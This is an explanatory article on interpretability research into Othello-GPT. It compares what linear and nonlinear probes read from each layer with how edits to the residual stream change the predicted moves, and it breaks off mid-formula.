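# Reading and editing the board, layer by layer, in Othello-playing transformers

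## The game, the model and the two measurements

Othello-GPT is a small neural network that predicts moves in the board game Othello. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained it only on lists of moves, without showing it the board or telling it the rules. They wanted to know whether a network that learns only to continue sequences memorizes a long list of correlations between moves or learns to compute the state of the board behind them. People ask the same kind of question about language models, where the answer is hard to check. It is easier to check in Othello because an ordinary program can replay the moves and print the true board at every step.

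Simple classifiers can recover the board from the network's internal activations at almost every stage of its computation. Researchers have also edited the board state encoded in these activations, and the predicted moves changed to match, but this works only at some stages, mostly in the middle. This mismatch between where reading and editing work is a clue to how the network works.

### Othello

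Two players, black and white, place discs on an 8×8 board. Four discs fill the centre at the start, two of each colour on opposite diagonals, and black moves first. A player may place a disc only on an empty tile, and only where it flanks at least one of the opponent's discs. Discs are flanked when they form an unbroken line, along a row, column or diagonal, between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour. Every flanked disc then flips to the player's colour. A player with no legal move passes. The game ends when neither player can move, and the player with more discs wins. Discs never leave the board, so a game has at most 60 moves.

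Flipping makes the board hard to work out from a list of moves. In Li and colleagues' labelling, black starts on D4 and E5 and white on D5 and E4, so black can open with C5, D6, E3 or F4. Suppose black plays C5. This flanks D5 against the black disc on E5, so D5 turns black. White answers with C6, which flanks D5 diagonally against E4 and turns it white again. D5 has now changed colour twice, but the list of moves, "C5, C6", doesn't include it.

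Later in the game, a move can flip discs farther away. Placing a black disc on A1 flips every disc from B1 to G1 if those six are white and H1 holds a black disc, and the same move can flip lines in other directions. It is easy to tell from the moves whether a tile is occupied, since an occupied tile stays occupied, but its colour depends on the order of moves across much of the board. For this reason, Nanda judges the board state much harder to compute in Othello than in chess in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, a post on the same network.

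A move to an empty tile is legal if, in at least one of the eight directions, a line of one or more opposing discs runs from the tile to a disc of the mover's colour. Changing the colour of a single disc can therefore make some moves legal and others illegal, including moves several tiles away. A move that flanks discs in two directions stays legal if only one of those lines is broken.

### Othello-GPT

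The network is a transformer, the design behind current language models. It predicts the next token from the ones before, using a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each tile outside the centre. It has 8 blocks, each with 8 attention heads, and represents each move position as a vector of 512 numbers. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) report in *From States to Dynamics* that the released model has 25.3 million parameters. The version they used accepts 59 moves and has a 61st token for a pass. The game records don't mark passes, so when one player passes, the other colour appears twice in a row, and counting moves does not always show whose turn it is.

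Li and colleagues trained one version on 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves and another on four-fifths of about 140,000 championship games between people, holding back the rest for validation. Most later work uses the synthetic version. Because its training games are random, every legal move is about as likely as any other, so the best possible prediction spreads its probability evenly over the legal moves and gives illegal moves none. The trained model comes close to this. In the positions Nanda examined, legal moves had log-probabilities of around −2 and illegal ones around −11, or probabilities of roughly 14% and 0.002%.

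On games held out from training, the synthetic version's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, repeated the test on the released synthetic model with 1,000 new random games and got a legal top prediction at 58,958 of 58,992 positions, an error rate of 0.06%. Directly after a pass, the top prediction was legal 98.67% of the time, and this drop makes sense because the input doesn't mark passes.

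Scoring only the model's top predictions slightly overstates how reliably it plays legal moves. Cao and colleagues had it generate whole games by sampling from its own probabilities, so it sometimes played unlikely moves, and 885 of 1,000 games were legal throughout. With 58 generated moves per game, that is about one illegal move in 500.

To test whether the network had memorised its training games, Li and colleagues trained a network on another set of 20 million games, from which they had removed every game that opened with C5, a quarter of the game tree. Its top predictions were illegal only 0.02% of the time on test sequences absent from its training data. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some boards from the missing quarter can still arise through a different order of moves, but the network receives only the moves, so stored sequences cannot explain the result.

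A network can pass this test without representing the full board, because rules of thumb can also generalise to new games. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained several networks of the same general design and found that even one with one block and one attention head predicts a legal move about 95% of the time. Finding out what the larger network computes therefore requires looking inside it.

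### From a list of moves to a prediction

Each move enters the network as an embedding, a learned vector of 512 numbers. These vectors start at random values, so the network initially has no information that B4 and C4 are neighbours. The vector then passes through the eight blocks, each of which adds something to it, and the running total is called the *residual stream*. Each move position in the game has its own stream, and the network predicts the next move from the stream at the latest position.

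A block adds to the stream in two steps. First comes attention, the only route by which information moves between positions. Each of the eight heads forms a weighted mixture of information from the current and earlier positions, never later ones, and adds the result to the stream. Then a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on each position separately. It expands the 512 numbers to 2,048 hidden units, applies a nonlinear function, maps the result back to 512 numbers and adds those as well. Writing $x^n$ for the stream after block $n$, and $m^n$ for the stream halfway through that block:

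$$m^n = x^{n-1} + \sum_{h=1}^{8}\mathrm{Att}_n^h(x^{n-1}), \qquad x^n = m^n + \mathrm{MLP}_n(m^n)$$

After the eighth block, a final linear map, the *unembedding*, turns the 512 numbers into one score per move, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

Blocks only add to the stream, so whatever one block writes stays there unless a later block cancels it. The network runs all positions through the same eight blocks in parallel. It has no loop, whereas an ordinary program would use one to update the board after every move. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, point out that updating the board move by move would take 60 blocks, one for each move in the longest game. Othello-GPT has only eight, so it has to compute each board some other way.

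### Reading the board with a probe

A *probe* is a small classifier that takes the residual stream at one layer and predicts the state of each tile. To train one, a researcher freezes Othello-GPT, runs many games through it, stores the stream at each position and labels every tile by replaying the game with an ordinary program. Each layer gets its own probe. A *linear probe* applies one matrix:

$$p(x) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wx)$$

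A linear probe assigns each state of each tile a direction in the 512-dimensional space. A *nonlinear probe* adds a hidden layer, $p(x) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_2 x))$, where ReLU sets negative values to zero. The labels can describe each tile by colour (black, white or empty) or relative to the player about to move (mine, theirs or empty), and this choice matters a great deal for linear probes.

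The moves determine the board completely, so the information needed to compute it is available from the start. Nanda gives the extreme case of a probe powerful enough to extract the moves from the activations and compute the board from scratch, whose accuracy would reveal nothing about Othello-GPT. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same caution to the nonlinear probes of the original experiments. A probe's accuracy is better evidence when the probe is simple, and when it does much worse on an untrained network of the same shape, a control that Li and colleagues ran. An accurate simple probe then means that the board is present at that layer in a form that takes little further computation to extract.

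The probe's score also needs a sensible baseline. Garg trained classifiers on which player had placed each disc and how long ago, without simulating flips or using the network. They got 80% of tiles right on the black/white labels, compared with 46% for always guessing the most common state. A probe that reaches 75% may therefore have picked up nothing about flipping, even though it scores well above 46%.

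### Changing the board with an edit

An *edit* changes the stream partway through the computation so that one tile reads as being in a different state. The rest of the network then runs on the altered numbers. Suppose black is to move, A1 is empty, B1 is white, C1 is black and D1 is empty, and A1 is legal only because of this line. An edit that makes C1 read as white leaves no black disc to close the line, so A1 is no longer legal on the edited board. If A1 drops out of the network's leading predictions while the moves that are still legal stay in, some later part of the computation responded to the state of C1.

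If the edited board has $N$ legal moves, Li and colleagues compare those with the network's top $N$ predictions and count as errors both the legal moves missing from the predictions and the illegal moves among them. This is stricter than checking only whether the predictions changed, because random damage to the activations could easily change them but has little chance of producing the legal moves of one particular altered board.

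A probe tests whether information is present in a readable form, and an edit tests whether later computation responds to it. Neither result implies the other. For example, if the middle blocks write the board into the stream and the next few blocks use it, the board can stay readable until the end even though no later block uses it. Nanda raises the possibility that probes in general pick up leftovers like this, or side effects of some more useful computation. Hazineh and colleagues found what looks like a readable but unused board in the last two layers, where their linear probes were close to their best but their edits had no apparent effect on the next move.

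An edit can also change the network's prediction without changing the board it represents. For example, adding the unembedding's vector for A1 to the final stream raises the score of A1 but doesn't change the colour of any disc. Success on the whole set of legal moves makes such a shortcut less likely, but does not rule it out at every layer. A poor probe score may only mean that the probe has the wrong form or the wrong labels for information that the network does use. Similarly, an edit may fail because later blocks restored the original board, or because it altered the stream in a way that the network's own computation never does.

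### Numbering the layers

Comparing the two measurements layer by layer requires numbering the layers consistently. Li and colleagues and Hazineh and colleagues count blocks from 1, so layer 5 is the residual stream after the fifth block. Nanda's post counts from 0, following TransformerLens, a software library for inspecting transformers. In the count from 1, his edits "after layer 4" act on layer 5, and the probe he trained on his layer 6 reads layer 7. Cao and colleagues use the same library, so their layer 5 is also one layer higher, layer 6, in the count from 1.

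| Layer, counted from 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens number | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Blocks still to run | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The column labels in Nanda and colleagues' probe results seem to refer to different layers for different probes. They label the columns $x^0$ to $x^7$ and define $x^0$ as the embedding, before any block has run. Yet their mine/theirs accuracies match those of Hazineh and colleagues for layers 1 to 8 to within a tenth of a percentage point in every column, so for that probe $x^0$ is almost certainly layer 1. The black/white rows seem to start one step earlier. Their accuracies at $x^0$ are barely higher than those from guessing each tile's most common colour, as one would expect from the embedding of a single move, and $x^1$ lines up with layer 1 in the other papers.

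## What probes recover at each layer

Once the layers are numbered the same way, probe results from different papers fit into one table. The linear probes apply one matrix to the residual stream, with 512 × 64 × 3 = 98,304 weights for all 64 tiles. The nonlinear probes add a hidden ReLU layer.

The table gives the error rate, the percentage of tiles that the probe misclassifies. After $t$ moves, $60-t$ tiles are empty, so on average about 47% of tiles are empty over a whole game. A probe that always predicts "empty" therefore has an error rate of about 53%.

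| Layer | Linear black/white, random network | Nonlinear black/white, random network | Linear black/white | Linear black/white | Linear black/white, shifted | Nonlinear black/white | Nonlinear black/white, shifted | Linear mine/theirs | Linear mine/theirs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Li and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Hazineh and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues | Hazineh and colleagues |
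| 1 | 26.7 | 25.5 | 21.9 | 24.3 | 25.2 | 11.3 | 11.4 | 9.1 | 9.2 |
| 2 | 27.1 | 25.4 | 20.5 | 24.2 | 25.1 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 27.6 | 25.5 | 20.4 | 24.3 | 25.0 | 4.8 | 3.7 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 20.6 | 24.3 | 25.0 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 28.3 | 26.0 | 21.1 | 24.4 | 25.1 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 28.5 | 26.2 | 21.6 | 24.6 | 25.2 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 28.7 | 26.2 | 22.2 | 25.1 | 25.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
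| 8 | 28.9 | 26.4 | 23.1 | 25.1 | – | 4.6 | – | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Li and colleagues repeated every fit with 100 random seeds, and the standard deviation never exceeded 0.1 percentage points. They assigned positions to the training and validation sets at random, so positions from the same game can appear in both sets. Nanda and colleagues instead tested on 1,000 separate games. The two papers' nonlinear errors are close, so this difference probably matters little. Hazineh and colleagues trained their own eight-block network rather than using the released one.

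"Shifted" marks figures corrected for an apparent offset in Nanda and colleagues' column labels. Their paper mentions no offset, so the correction is inferred from the numbers, but two further results support it. In the column they label $x^0$, their linear black/white probe is right on 62.2% of tiles. Garg reached 62% with classifiers that received only the tile's location and the move number, about as much information as a probe could get from the embedding of a single move. In the same column, Nanda and colleagues' mine/theirs probe is right on 90.9% of tiles. That is too high for the embedding alone, from which they could tell empty from occupied tiles with only 76.8% accuracy.

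### Why a linear probe misses the colours

A linear probe fails on black/white labels but succeeds on mine/theirs labels at the same layer of the same network. The opening from the previous section shows how the two sets of labels differ. Black plays C5 and flips D5 to black, then white plays C6 and flips D5 back to white. Neither move flips the black disc on E5, so its black/white label stays the same, but its mine/theirs label switches each turn.

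| Position | Player to move | D5 | E5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After C5 | White | black, theirs | black, theirs |
| After C6 | Black | white, theirs | black, mine |

E5 stays black but goes from "theirs" to "mine" because it is now black's turn. D5 changes colour but is "theirs" both times. If the residual stream has a direction for "E5 is mine", the value along it changes sign every turn unless a move flips the disc, so a probe for "E5 is black" would have to give the same answer for values of opposite sign.

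The colour does follow from the mine/theirs value together with whose turn it is. Let $r$ be $+1$ for a disc that is mine and $-1$ for one that is theirs, and let $s$ be $+1$ when black is to move and $-1$ when white is. The disc is black when $r$ and $s$ agree and white when they differ. This is the exclusive-or (XOR) pattern, the standard example of something that a linear classifier cannot learn. Suppose a linear score $ar + bs + c$ were positive for every black disc and negative for every white one. The two black cases require

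$$a + b + c > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad -a - b + c > 0,$$

which add up to $c > 0$. The two white cases require

$$a - b + c < 0 \quad\text{and}\quad -a + b + c < 0,$$

which add up to $c < 0$. No choice of weights satisfies all four. Two hidden ReLU units are enough to solve the problem, since $\mathrm{ReLU}(r+s) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-r-s)$ equals 2 for a black disc and 0 for a white one.

Nanda speculated that the original nonlinear probes worked this way, extracting the turn and the mine/theirs value and combining them. He got the idea from a single neuron in the sixth block, which responded to white on D1 and black on E2 on odd moves, and to the same two tiles with the colours swapped on even moves. He also tested a consequence of the idea. If the player to move is always the same, $s$ is constant and the colour is $r$ or $-r$, so a linear probe should work. Nanda trained linear probes on only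 the odd or only the even moves and got nearly perfect accuracy. A probe trained on one half also worked reasonably well on the other half once he reversed its output.

There is some evidence that whose turn it is can also be read easily. In a 2025 blog post, Wong describes probes on a smaller network trained on 6×6 Othello, with eight blocks of eight heads and a stream of 256 numbers. A linear probe distinguished odd from even positions with 100% accuracy from the middle of the first block until late in the network. This is a different network, and parity may not match the turn once a player has passed, but the result shows that a network of this kind can hold both inputs to the XOR in linear form.

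Garg's results on the original network fit the same explanation. He trained nonlinear probes for both codings on the same small sample, about 4,700 positions per tile. The probes reached 98.5% on mine/theirs labels but only 89.2% on black/white labels. To predict black/white labels, a nonlinear probe has to learn the XOR from examples, separately for each tile, which takes more data than predicting mine/theirs labels.

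The mine/theirs coding also suits the task because swapping the colour of every disc and the player to move leaves the legal moves unchanged, so a network that plays both sides can use one set of rules for both. Nanda and colleagues and Hazineh and colleagues both found attention heads that attend only to every other move, and so gather one player's moves at a time.

### How much of the accuracy depends on flips

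A probe that identified every empty tile and guessed disc colours at random would have an error of about 26.5%, because 53% of tiles hold a disc and half of those guesses would be wrong. The linear black/white probes do little better. Their error stays between 24% and 26% at every layer in the results of Hazineh and colleagues and of Nanda and colleagues. Li and colleagues' linear probes have an error about four points lower at their best, but it never falls below 20%. None of the three papers explains this gap.

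Probes on a network with random weights also come close to the coin-toss figure. An untrained network still passes on much of the information about which moves were played, but it does not compute flips, so probing it shows how much of the board a nonlinear probe can work out by itself. Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes improved on the linear ones by only one to three points on the random network, compared with 10 to 21 points on the trained one, so most of the improvement on the trained network comes from what that network has computed.

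Nanda and colleagues report a much lower baseline of 34–37% accuracy for a linear probe on a random network. Any properly trained probe can learn to always answer "empty", which would be more accurate, so Li and colleagues' figures are the better comparison.

A random network is a weak baseline, though, because random weights also scramble the moves. Garg's placement classifiers, which never simulate a flip, are a stricter baseline. Given only the tile and the move number, they classify 62% of tiles correctly. Adding whether either player used the tile in the last four moves, and how far it lies from the latest move, raises this to 66%. Adding who placed each disc, and how long ago, raises it to the 80% mentioned earlier. Most of that accuracy comes from empty tiles. On occupied tiles alone, the best classifier is right 64% of the time.

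Garg calls the score without flips the *floor* and expresses each probe's accuracy as a share of the *headroom*, the distance from the floor to the highest possible score. The moves determine the board, so the highest possible score is 1:

$$U = \frac{\text{probe accuracy} - \text{floor}}{1 - \text{floor}}$$

| Probe, at its best layer | Accuracy | Floor | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear black/white | 74.5% | 80% | −30% |
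| Nonlinear black/white | 89.2% | 80% | 45% |
| Linear mine/theirs | 98.6% | 81% | 92% |

The linear black/white probe does worse than classifiers that don't use the network's activations. This is partly because these classifiers can be nonlinear, but even a linear classifier on the placement features reaches 76%. Garg also gave a linear probe the placement features and the residual stream together. Adding the stream changed accuracy by −0.1 points for black/white labels and raised it by 18 points for mine/theirs labels. The stream therefore adds no linearly readable information about absolute colour beyond what disc placement gives. This is a little less clear for Li and colleagues' linear probes, whose best accuracy of 79.6% is above the linear baseline and just below the nonlinear one.

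Garg acknowledges that the nonlinear probe's 45% is lower than such a probe can reach, because the training sample was small. Li and colleagues' best nonlinear probe reached 98.3% accuracy, which would close about nine-tenths of the gap between the same baseline and perfect accuracy.

Cao and colleagues tested more directly whether the probe reads flips. They collected 1,000 positions in which a move flips exactly one disc, and paired each move with another legal move from the same position that leaves that disc unflipped. For that disc, the probe's score for "mine" minus its score for "theirs" differed by 14.0 on average between the two moves. That gap is enough to shift the odds from about 1,000 to 1 for one state to 1,000 to 1 for the other, so the probe responds to flips and does not merely guess from which player placed the disc.

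### How the board builds up over the layers

After one block, the linear mine/theirs probe already classifies 91% of tiles correctly, which leaves an average of about six wrong tiles on each board of 64. The average falls to about one wrong tile at layer 4 and to a third of a tile from layer 6 on, with the errors concentrated late in the game.

Comparing Hazineh and colleagues' accuracies with Garg's floor of 81% gives a rough estimate of how much of the flipping the network has computed at each layer. The probe recovers about 52% of the gap between that floor and 100% at layer 1, 73% at layer 2, 85% at layer 3, 91% at layer 4, 95% at layer 5 and 97% from layer 6 on. The figures are approximate because the two papers used different networks and games, but the pattern is fairly clear. Each block resolves part of what the previous ones left, and little remains for the last three. Nanda likewise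 describes the board as fully computed by layer 5 in this numbering.

Almost all of the early errors are about disc colour. A tile is empty unless someone has played there, and one round of attention can collect that information from all earlier positions. Nanda and colleagues probed the stream after the first block's attention but before its MLP, and could tell empty from occupied tiles with 98.9% accuracy. The 9% error at layer 1 must therefore come mainly from discs whose colour the probe gets wrong, about one disc in six.

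Wong probed the network after each attention layer and each MLP, and found the same order of events at these half-block steps. The probe for empty tiles reached 99.99% accuracy in the middle of the second block. The probe for theirs against mine, scored only on occupied tiles, reached 99.1% in the middle of the sixth. The smaller network cannot be updating the board one move at a time either, because that would take 31 layers for a full game on the 6×6 board, and accuracy levelled off after about five. Wong had first suspected this kind of update, in which the network takes the previous board and applies the latest captures. Linear probes for the previous board did almost as well as those for the current one, which is consistent with that idea.

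The original network also represents captures linearly. Nanda and colleagues trained probes to identify the tiles flipped by the latest move. Since few tiles flip on each move, they scored the probes with F1, which combines the share of flipped tiles the probe finds with the share of tiles it marks as flipped that really were. The F1 score rose from 0.75 in the first column of their results to 0.97 in the sixth, then fell to 0.96. If these columns follow the mine/theirs numbering, the flips become readable over the same layers as the board, and the score peaks at layer 6.

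How well a probe recovers the board at a given layer seems to depend much more on how many blocks have run than on how many remain. Hazineh and colleagues trained networks with one, four and eight blocks, and their probes after the first block did about equally well in all of them.

Li and colleagues found that nonlinear probes with more hidden units read the board more accurately. They also sorted the tiles by how many moves had passed since each one last changed. Probes of moderate size did best on tiles that had last changed some time ago, but not very long ago. Li and colleagues conclude that the network takes a while to register a change and later partly forgets it. Given the XOR explanation, these smaller probes may instead have used their limited capacity to fit the most common cases.

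In the same analysis, they say that accuracy peaks midway through the network. That is true of the version they trained on championship games, where the nonlinear probe's error falls from 12.8% at layer 1 to 9.4% at layer 4 and rises to 12.4% at layer 8, but in the version trained on synthetic games the error keeps falling until layer 7. The championship network also plays illegal moves far more often, so its weaker representation of the board is unsurprising.

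### The loss at layer 8

The error rate of Li and colleagues' nonlinear probe rises from 1.7% at layer 7 to 4.6% at layer 8, or from about one wrong tile per board to three. The standard deviation across seeds at layer 8 is 0.05 percentage points, so an unlucky fit does not explain the increase. A natural interpretation is that the last block starts to discard information about the board.

The mine/theirs probe results are evidence against this. The error stays at 0.5% in Hazineh and colleagues' results and rises from 0.4% to 0.5% in Nanda and colleagues'. Cao and colleagues probed the released network after every block and found accuracies of 99.40%, 99.48% and 99.43% at layers 6, 7 and 8, measured on 58,000 positions from 1,000 held-out games. They determined whose turn it was by replaying each game instead of counting moves, so passes do not distort the labels. Accuracy falls by only 0.05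 percentage points across the last block, so the probe can still recover the board from the final layer.

The loss therefore concerns the black/white coding, and the table's only nonlinear-probe result at layer 8 is from Li and colleagues. In Nanda and colleagues' own table, the nonlinear row ends with an error of 1.7%. Once the offset in the column labels is corrected, this is the result for layer 7, where Li and colleagues also found 1.7%. Without the correction, the column appears to be the last layer, and the figure would contradict Li and colleagues' 4.6% there.

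The XOR explanation suggests why black/white accuracy suffers while mine/theirs accuracy does not. To name a disc's colour, a probe needs both the mine/theirs value and the turn. If the last block made the turn harder to read, the nonlinear black/white probe would lose accuracy but the mine/theirs probe would not. Misreading the turn gives the wrong colour for every disc, and discs cover about 53% of the tiles, so misreading it in 5% to 6% of positions would account for the extra 2.9 points of error. Keeping the turn readable is of little use at this stage, since the network has already found the legal moves. In Wong's smaller network, the layers from which odd and even positions can be read perfectly also end before the last block.

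This is a conjecture, and another explanation is possible. The last blocks write the scores of the next moves into the residual stream, and the XOR may be harder to fit with a hidden layer of fixed size when so much else is present. Training a linear probe at layers 7 and 8 of the original network to predict whose turn it is would help decide between the two explanations.

### Similar directions at neighbouring layers

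Nanda and colleagues used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, to compare the directions of their mine/theirs probes across layers. Averaged over all tiles and states, the directions were similar. They take this as a sign that the network refines one representation step by step instead of repeatedly replacing it. The accuracy of the eight probes alone would not show this, because each layer has its own probe and could encode the board differently.

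Nanda's earlier experiments support this. He trained his probe on layer 7, and its directions matched the board at layer 5 closely enough for him to use them in edits there. They might not have matched, because by layer 7 two more blocks have used the board to compute other things that correlate with it, and the probe could have learned those instead.

The probe directions for different tiles are also related. Li and colleagues projected their probes' weights into a few dimensions and drew lines between neighbouring tiles, and the result resembled the board's grid. A more jumbled grid also appeared for the random network, so some of this pattern comes from the moves themselves rather than from training. At layer 6, Cao and colleagues used a more constrained linear probe, which gives each tile and each state its own vector and combines them through a single map shared by all tiles. It read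 99.20% of tiles correctly with 56,582 weights, compared with 99.37% for the ordinary linear probe with 98,304. The network's coding of the board is therefore regular enough that a linear probe gains little accuracy from fitting each tile's directions independently.

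## Edits with a nonlinear probe, from a starting layer to the last

To test whether later blocks respond to the board that a nonlinear probe reads, Li and colleagues kept the trained probe's weights fixed and adjusted the residual stream until the probe's output matched a board of their choosing. They repeated the edit at every layer from a starting layer, $L_s$, through layer 8, and compared different starting layers.

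### One edit, step by step

Each test case consists of a partial game, one tile and a new state for that tile. Suppose that 20 moves have been played, that C4 holds a white disc and that the edit should make it black. With $L_s = 4$, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Run the 20 moves through the first four blocks as usual.
2. Apply the layer-4 probe for C4 to the residual stream at the 20th position. It reads C4 as white.
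3. Change the 512 numbers of that stream in small steps, each of which makes the probe give more probability to black.
4. Put the changed vector back and run the next block.
5. Edit the output of that block in the same way, using the probe for its layer, and continue until layer 8 has been edited too. Then apply the unembedding.

Each small step in the third item follows this formula:

$$x' \leftarrow x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}(p_\theta(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

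Here $x$ is the stream, $p_\theta$ is the probe, $B'$ is the edited board and $\alpha$ sets the step size. The cross-entropy loss $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is the negative logarithm of the probability the probe assigns to the new state, so it is large while the probe still classifies C4 as white. The gradient points in the direction that raises the loss fastest, so subtracting it lowers the loss.

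For a probe of the form $\mathrm{softmax}(W_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_2x))$, the gradient for one tile works out as

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}}{\partial x} = W_2^\top D\,W_1^\top (p - y),$$

where $p$ holds the probe's three probabilities, $y$ is 1 for the new state and 0 for the other two, and $D$ keeps the active hidden units and drops the rest. Because moving $x$ can switch hidden units on or off, the direction of the edit can change from one step to the next. A linear probe's directions are fixed. Nanda and colleagues used such directions for edits and describe their method as much simpler than gradient descent.

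The factor $p - y$ shrinks as the edit succeeds. Its entry for black is −0.999 when the probe gives black a probability of 0.1%, and −0.01 when the probability is 99%. The edit at the next layer therefore changes little if the probe already classifies C4 as black there. It changes more if a block has turned the tile back to white, as happened one layer after the first edit in an example from Li and colleagues.

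### Why they edited more than one layer

In the example, the network computes 160 vectors, one for each of the 20 positions at each of the 8 layers. The procedure edits only the five at the last position, from layer 4 to layer 8. These edits don't change the vectors at the 19 earlier positions, because attention never passes information from later positions to earlier ones.

These unedited positions still hold information about the real game, and attention heads in later blocks can move it into the last position. Li and colleagues therefore expected an edit at a single layer to have little effect, and repeated the edit after every later block.

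Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) return to this choice in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*. The streams at all positions of one layer together determine everything the network computes afterwards. The last position's stream is enough to determine the next-move prediction only at layer 8, where no attention remains. An edit to that stream at layer 4 leaves most of the input to the fifth block unchanged. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suggest that a future method might get a strong effect by editing all positions at one layer.

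They also compare the residual stream to scratch paper, where several blocks write parts of the board and several blocks use them. If so, one layer can be enough to read the board, but changing the prediction may require edits at several.

Kenneth Li's article in The Gradient, *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* (2023), had made the stronger claim that the higher layers predict moves solely from the edited activations, without unwanted influence from the original moves. But the original moves can still affect the last position through attention, and the repeated edits counteract this influence without removing it.

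### Counting wrong moves

If the edited board has $N$ legal moves, the *legal-move error* is the number of illegal moves among the network's top $N$ (false positives) plus the number of legal moves missing from the top $N$ (false negatives).

Suppose the legal moves are {a, b, c} on the real board and {b, c, d} on the edited one. The table gives the score for several possible outcomes.

| Outcome of the edit | Top three moves | False positives | False negatives | Error |
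|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions do not change | a, b, c | a | d | 2 |
| Predictions match the edited board | b, c, d | none | none | 0 |
| Move a drops out, but an illegal move replaces it | b, c, e | e | d | 2 |
| The edit scrambles the predictions | e, f, g | e, f, g | b, c, d | 6 |

An edit that suppresses move a without promoting move d scores no better than no edit, and a destructive edit scores worse. Both lists always have $N$ moves, so every false positive comes with a false negative and the error is always even.

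The *null baseline*, the score without any edit, averages 2.68 on one half of the benchmark and 2.59 on the other. The sets of legal moves before and after an edit differ by only 2.12 tiles on average. The baselines may be higher because of how errors are counted. If the edited board keeps a, b and c legal and adds d, the sets differ by one tile. The unedited network's top four moves then include an illegal move in place of d, which counts as two errors.

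### Reachable and unreachable boards

The benchmark has 2,000 cases. Half are "natural", meaning that legal play can reach the board, and half are "unnatural", meaning that it can't. These labels must refer to the edited boards, since the original board in every case comes from a legal game.

Li gives a board with two disconnected blocks of discs as an example of an unnatural board. Such a board cannot arise in play, because every new disc goes next to an opposing disc, directly or diagonally, and discs never leave the board, so they always form one connected group. Changing a single tile can break this connection, for example by emptying a tile that links two parts of the group.

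No sequence of moves leads to an unnatural board, so the network cannot have learned which moves are legal there from a training game that reached it. Li and colleagues therefore intended these boards as the harder test.

### Results at the best starting layer

The main text of the paper reports the lowest errors at $L_s = 4$, with edits at five layers.

| Benchmark | No edit | Edits at layers 4 to 8 |
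|---|---|---|
| Natural boards | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Unnatural boards | 2.59 | 0.06 |

The edits remove about 96% of the baseline error on natural boards and 98% on unnatural ones. The remaining error on natural boards averages 0.12 over 1,000 cases. Each case with a mistake adds at least 2 to the total, so at most about 60 cases contain a mistake. On unnatural boards, at most about 30 do. So in the great majority of cases, the network ranks every legal move of the edited board above every illegal one.

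Unreachable boards are no harder than reachable ones, possibly because whether a move is legal depends only on the lines that run out from its tile. Each of those lines can look ordinary even if the whole board could never occur, so a network that checks lines would not need to have been trained on similar boards.

The legal-move error ignores how much probability each move gets, so Li and colleagues also computed two other measures. One is the F1 score, which for two lists of $N$ moves equals

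$$F_1 = 1 - \frac{\text{legal-move error}}{2N}.$$

In the example with three legal moves, an error of 2 gives an F1 of 0.67. F1 only rescales the error in each case, so its agreement with the error adds little evidence.

The other measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the network's probabilities and an even spread over the legal moves. A softmax gives every illegal move some probability, so the divergence is finite only in one direction:

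$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\ \text{legal}} \log\frac{1/N}{p_i}$$

The divergence is 0 when each legal move has probability $1/N$, and grows when a legal move has very little probability. If an edit raises d from a log-probability of −11, which is typical of illegal moves, to a probability of 10%, and leaves a, b and c at 30% each, the top three are unchanged and the error stays at 2, but the divergence falls from about 3.3 to 0.5. The divergence can therefore detect a partly successful edit that the error misses. Li and colleagues report that all three measures show a similar trend, so the shape of the curve does not depend on counting only the top moves.

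### Which tiles a move depends on

A low error could still hide changes to tiles that happen not to affect the legal moves. To make what they call *latent saliency maps*, Li and colleagues took the network's top move, edited one tile at a time from $L_s = 4$, and measured how far that move's probability fell.

In the maps for the synthetic version, the largest drops come from the tiles that make the move legal. The maps also show that when a move flanks several discs in a line, only the first contributes to the prediction, which is consistent with the rules. Suppose black can play A1 because B1 and C1 are white and D1 is black. If B1 turns black, A1 no longer has a white disc next to it in that line, and the move becomes illegal unless another line supports it. If C1 turns black instead, A1 still flanks B1, so the move stays legal. Similarly, when a move flanks discs along two lines, breaking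 one line does not remove the prediction.

A general disturbance of the activations would be unlikely to produce this pattern. But the maps are individual examples, so they do not measure how often an edit has side effects.

### The curve over starting layers

The error rises on both sides of $L_s = 4$, so starting earlier makes the edits less accurate even though it changes more layers. Li and colleagues suggest that edits at the early layers do harm because the board representation there is not yet reliable, and that editing only the last layers does worse because the network has too little computation left to adapt its prediction.

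The layers in each run overlap heavily. Starting at layer 1 means editing all eight layers, starting at layer 4 means editing layers 4 to 8, and starting at layer 8 means editing only the last. If $E(k)$ is the error when the run starts at layer $k$, then

$$E(k) - E(k+1)$$

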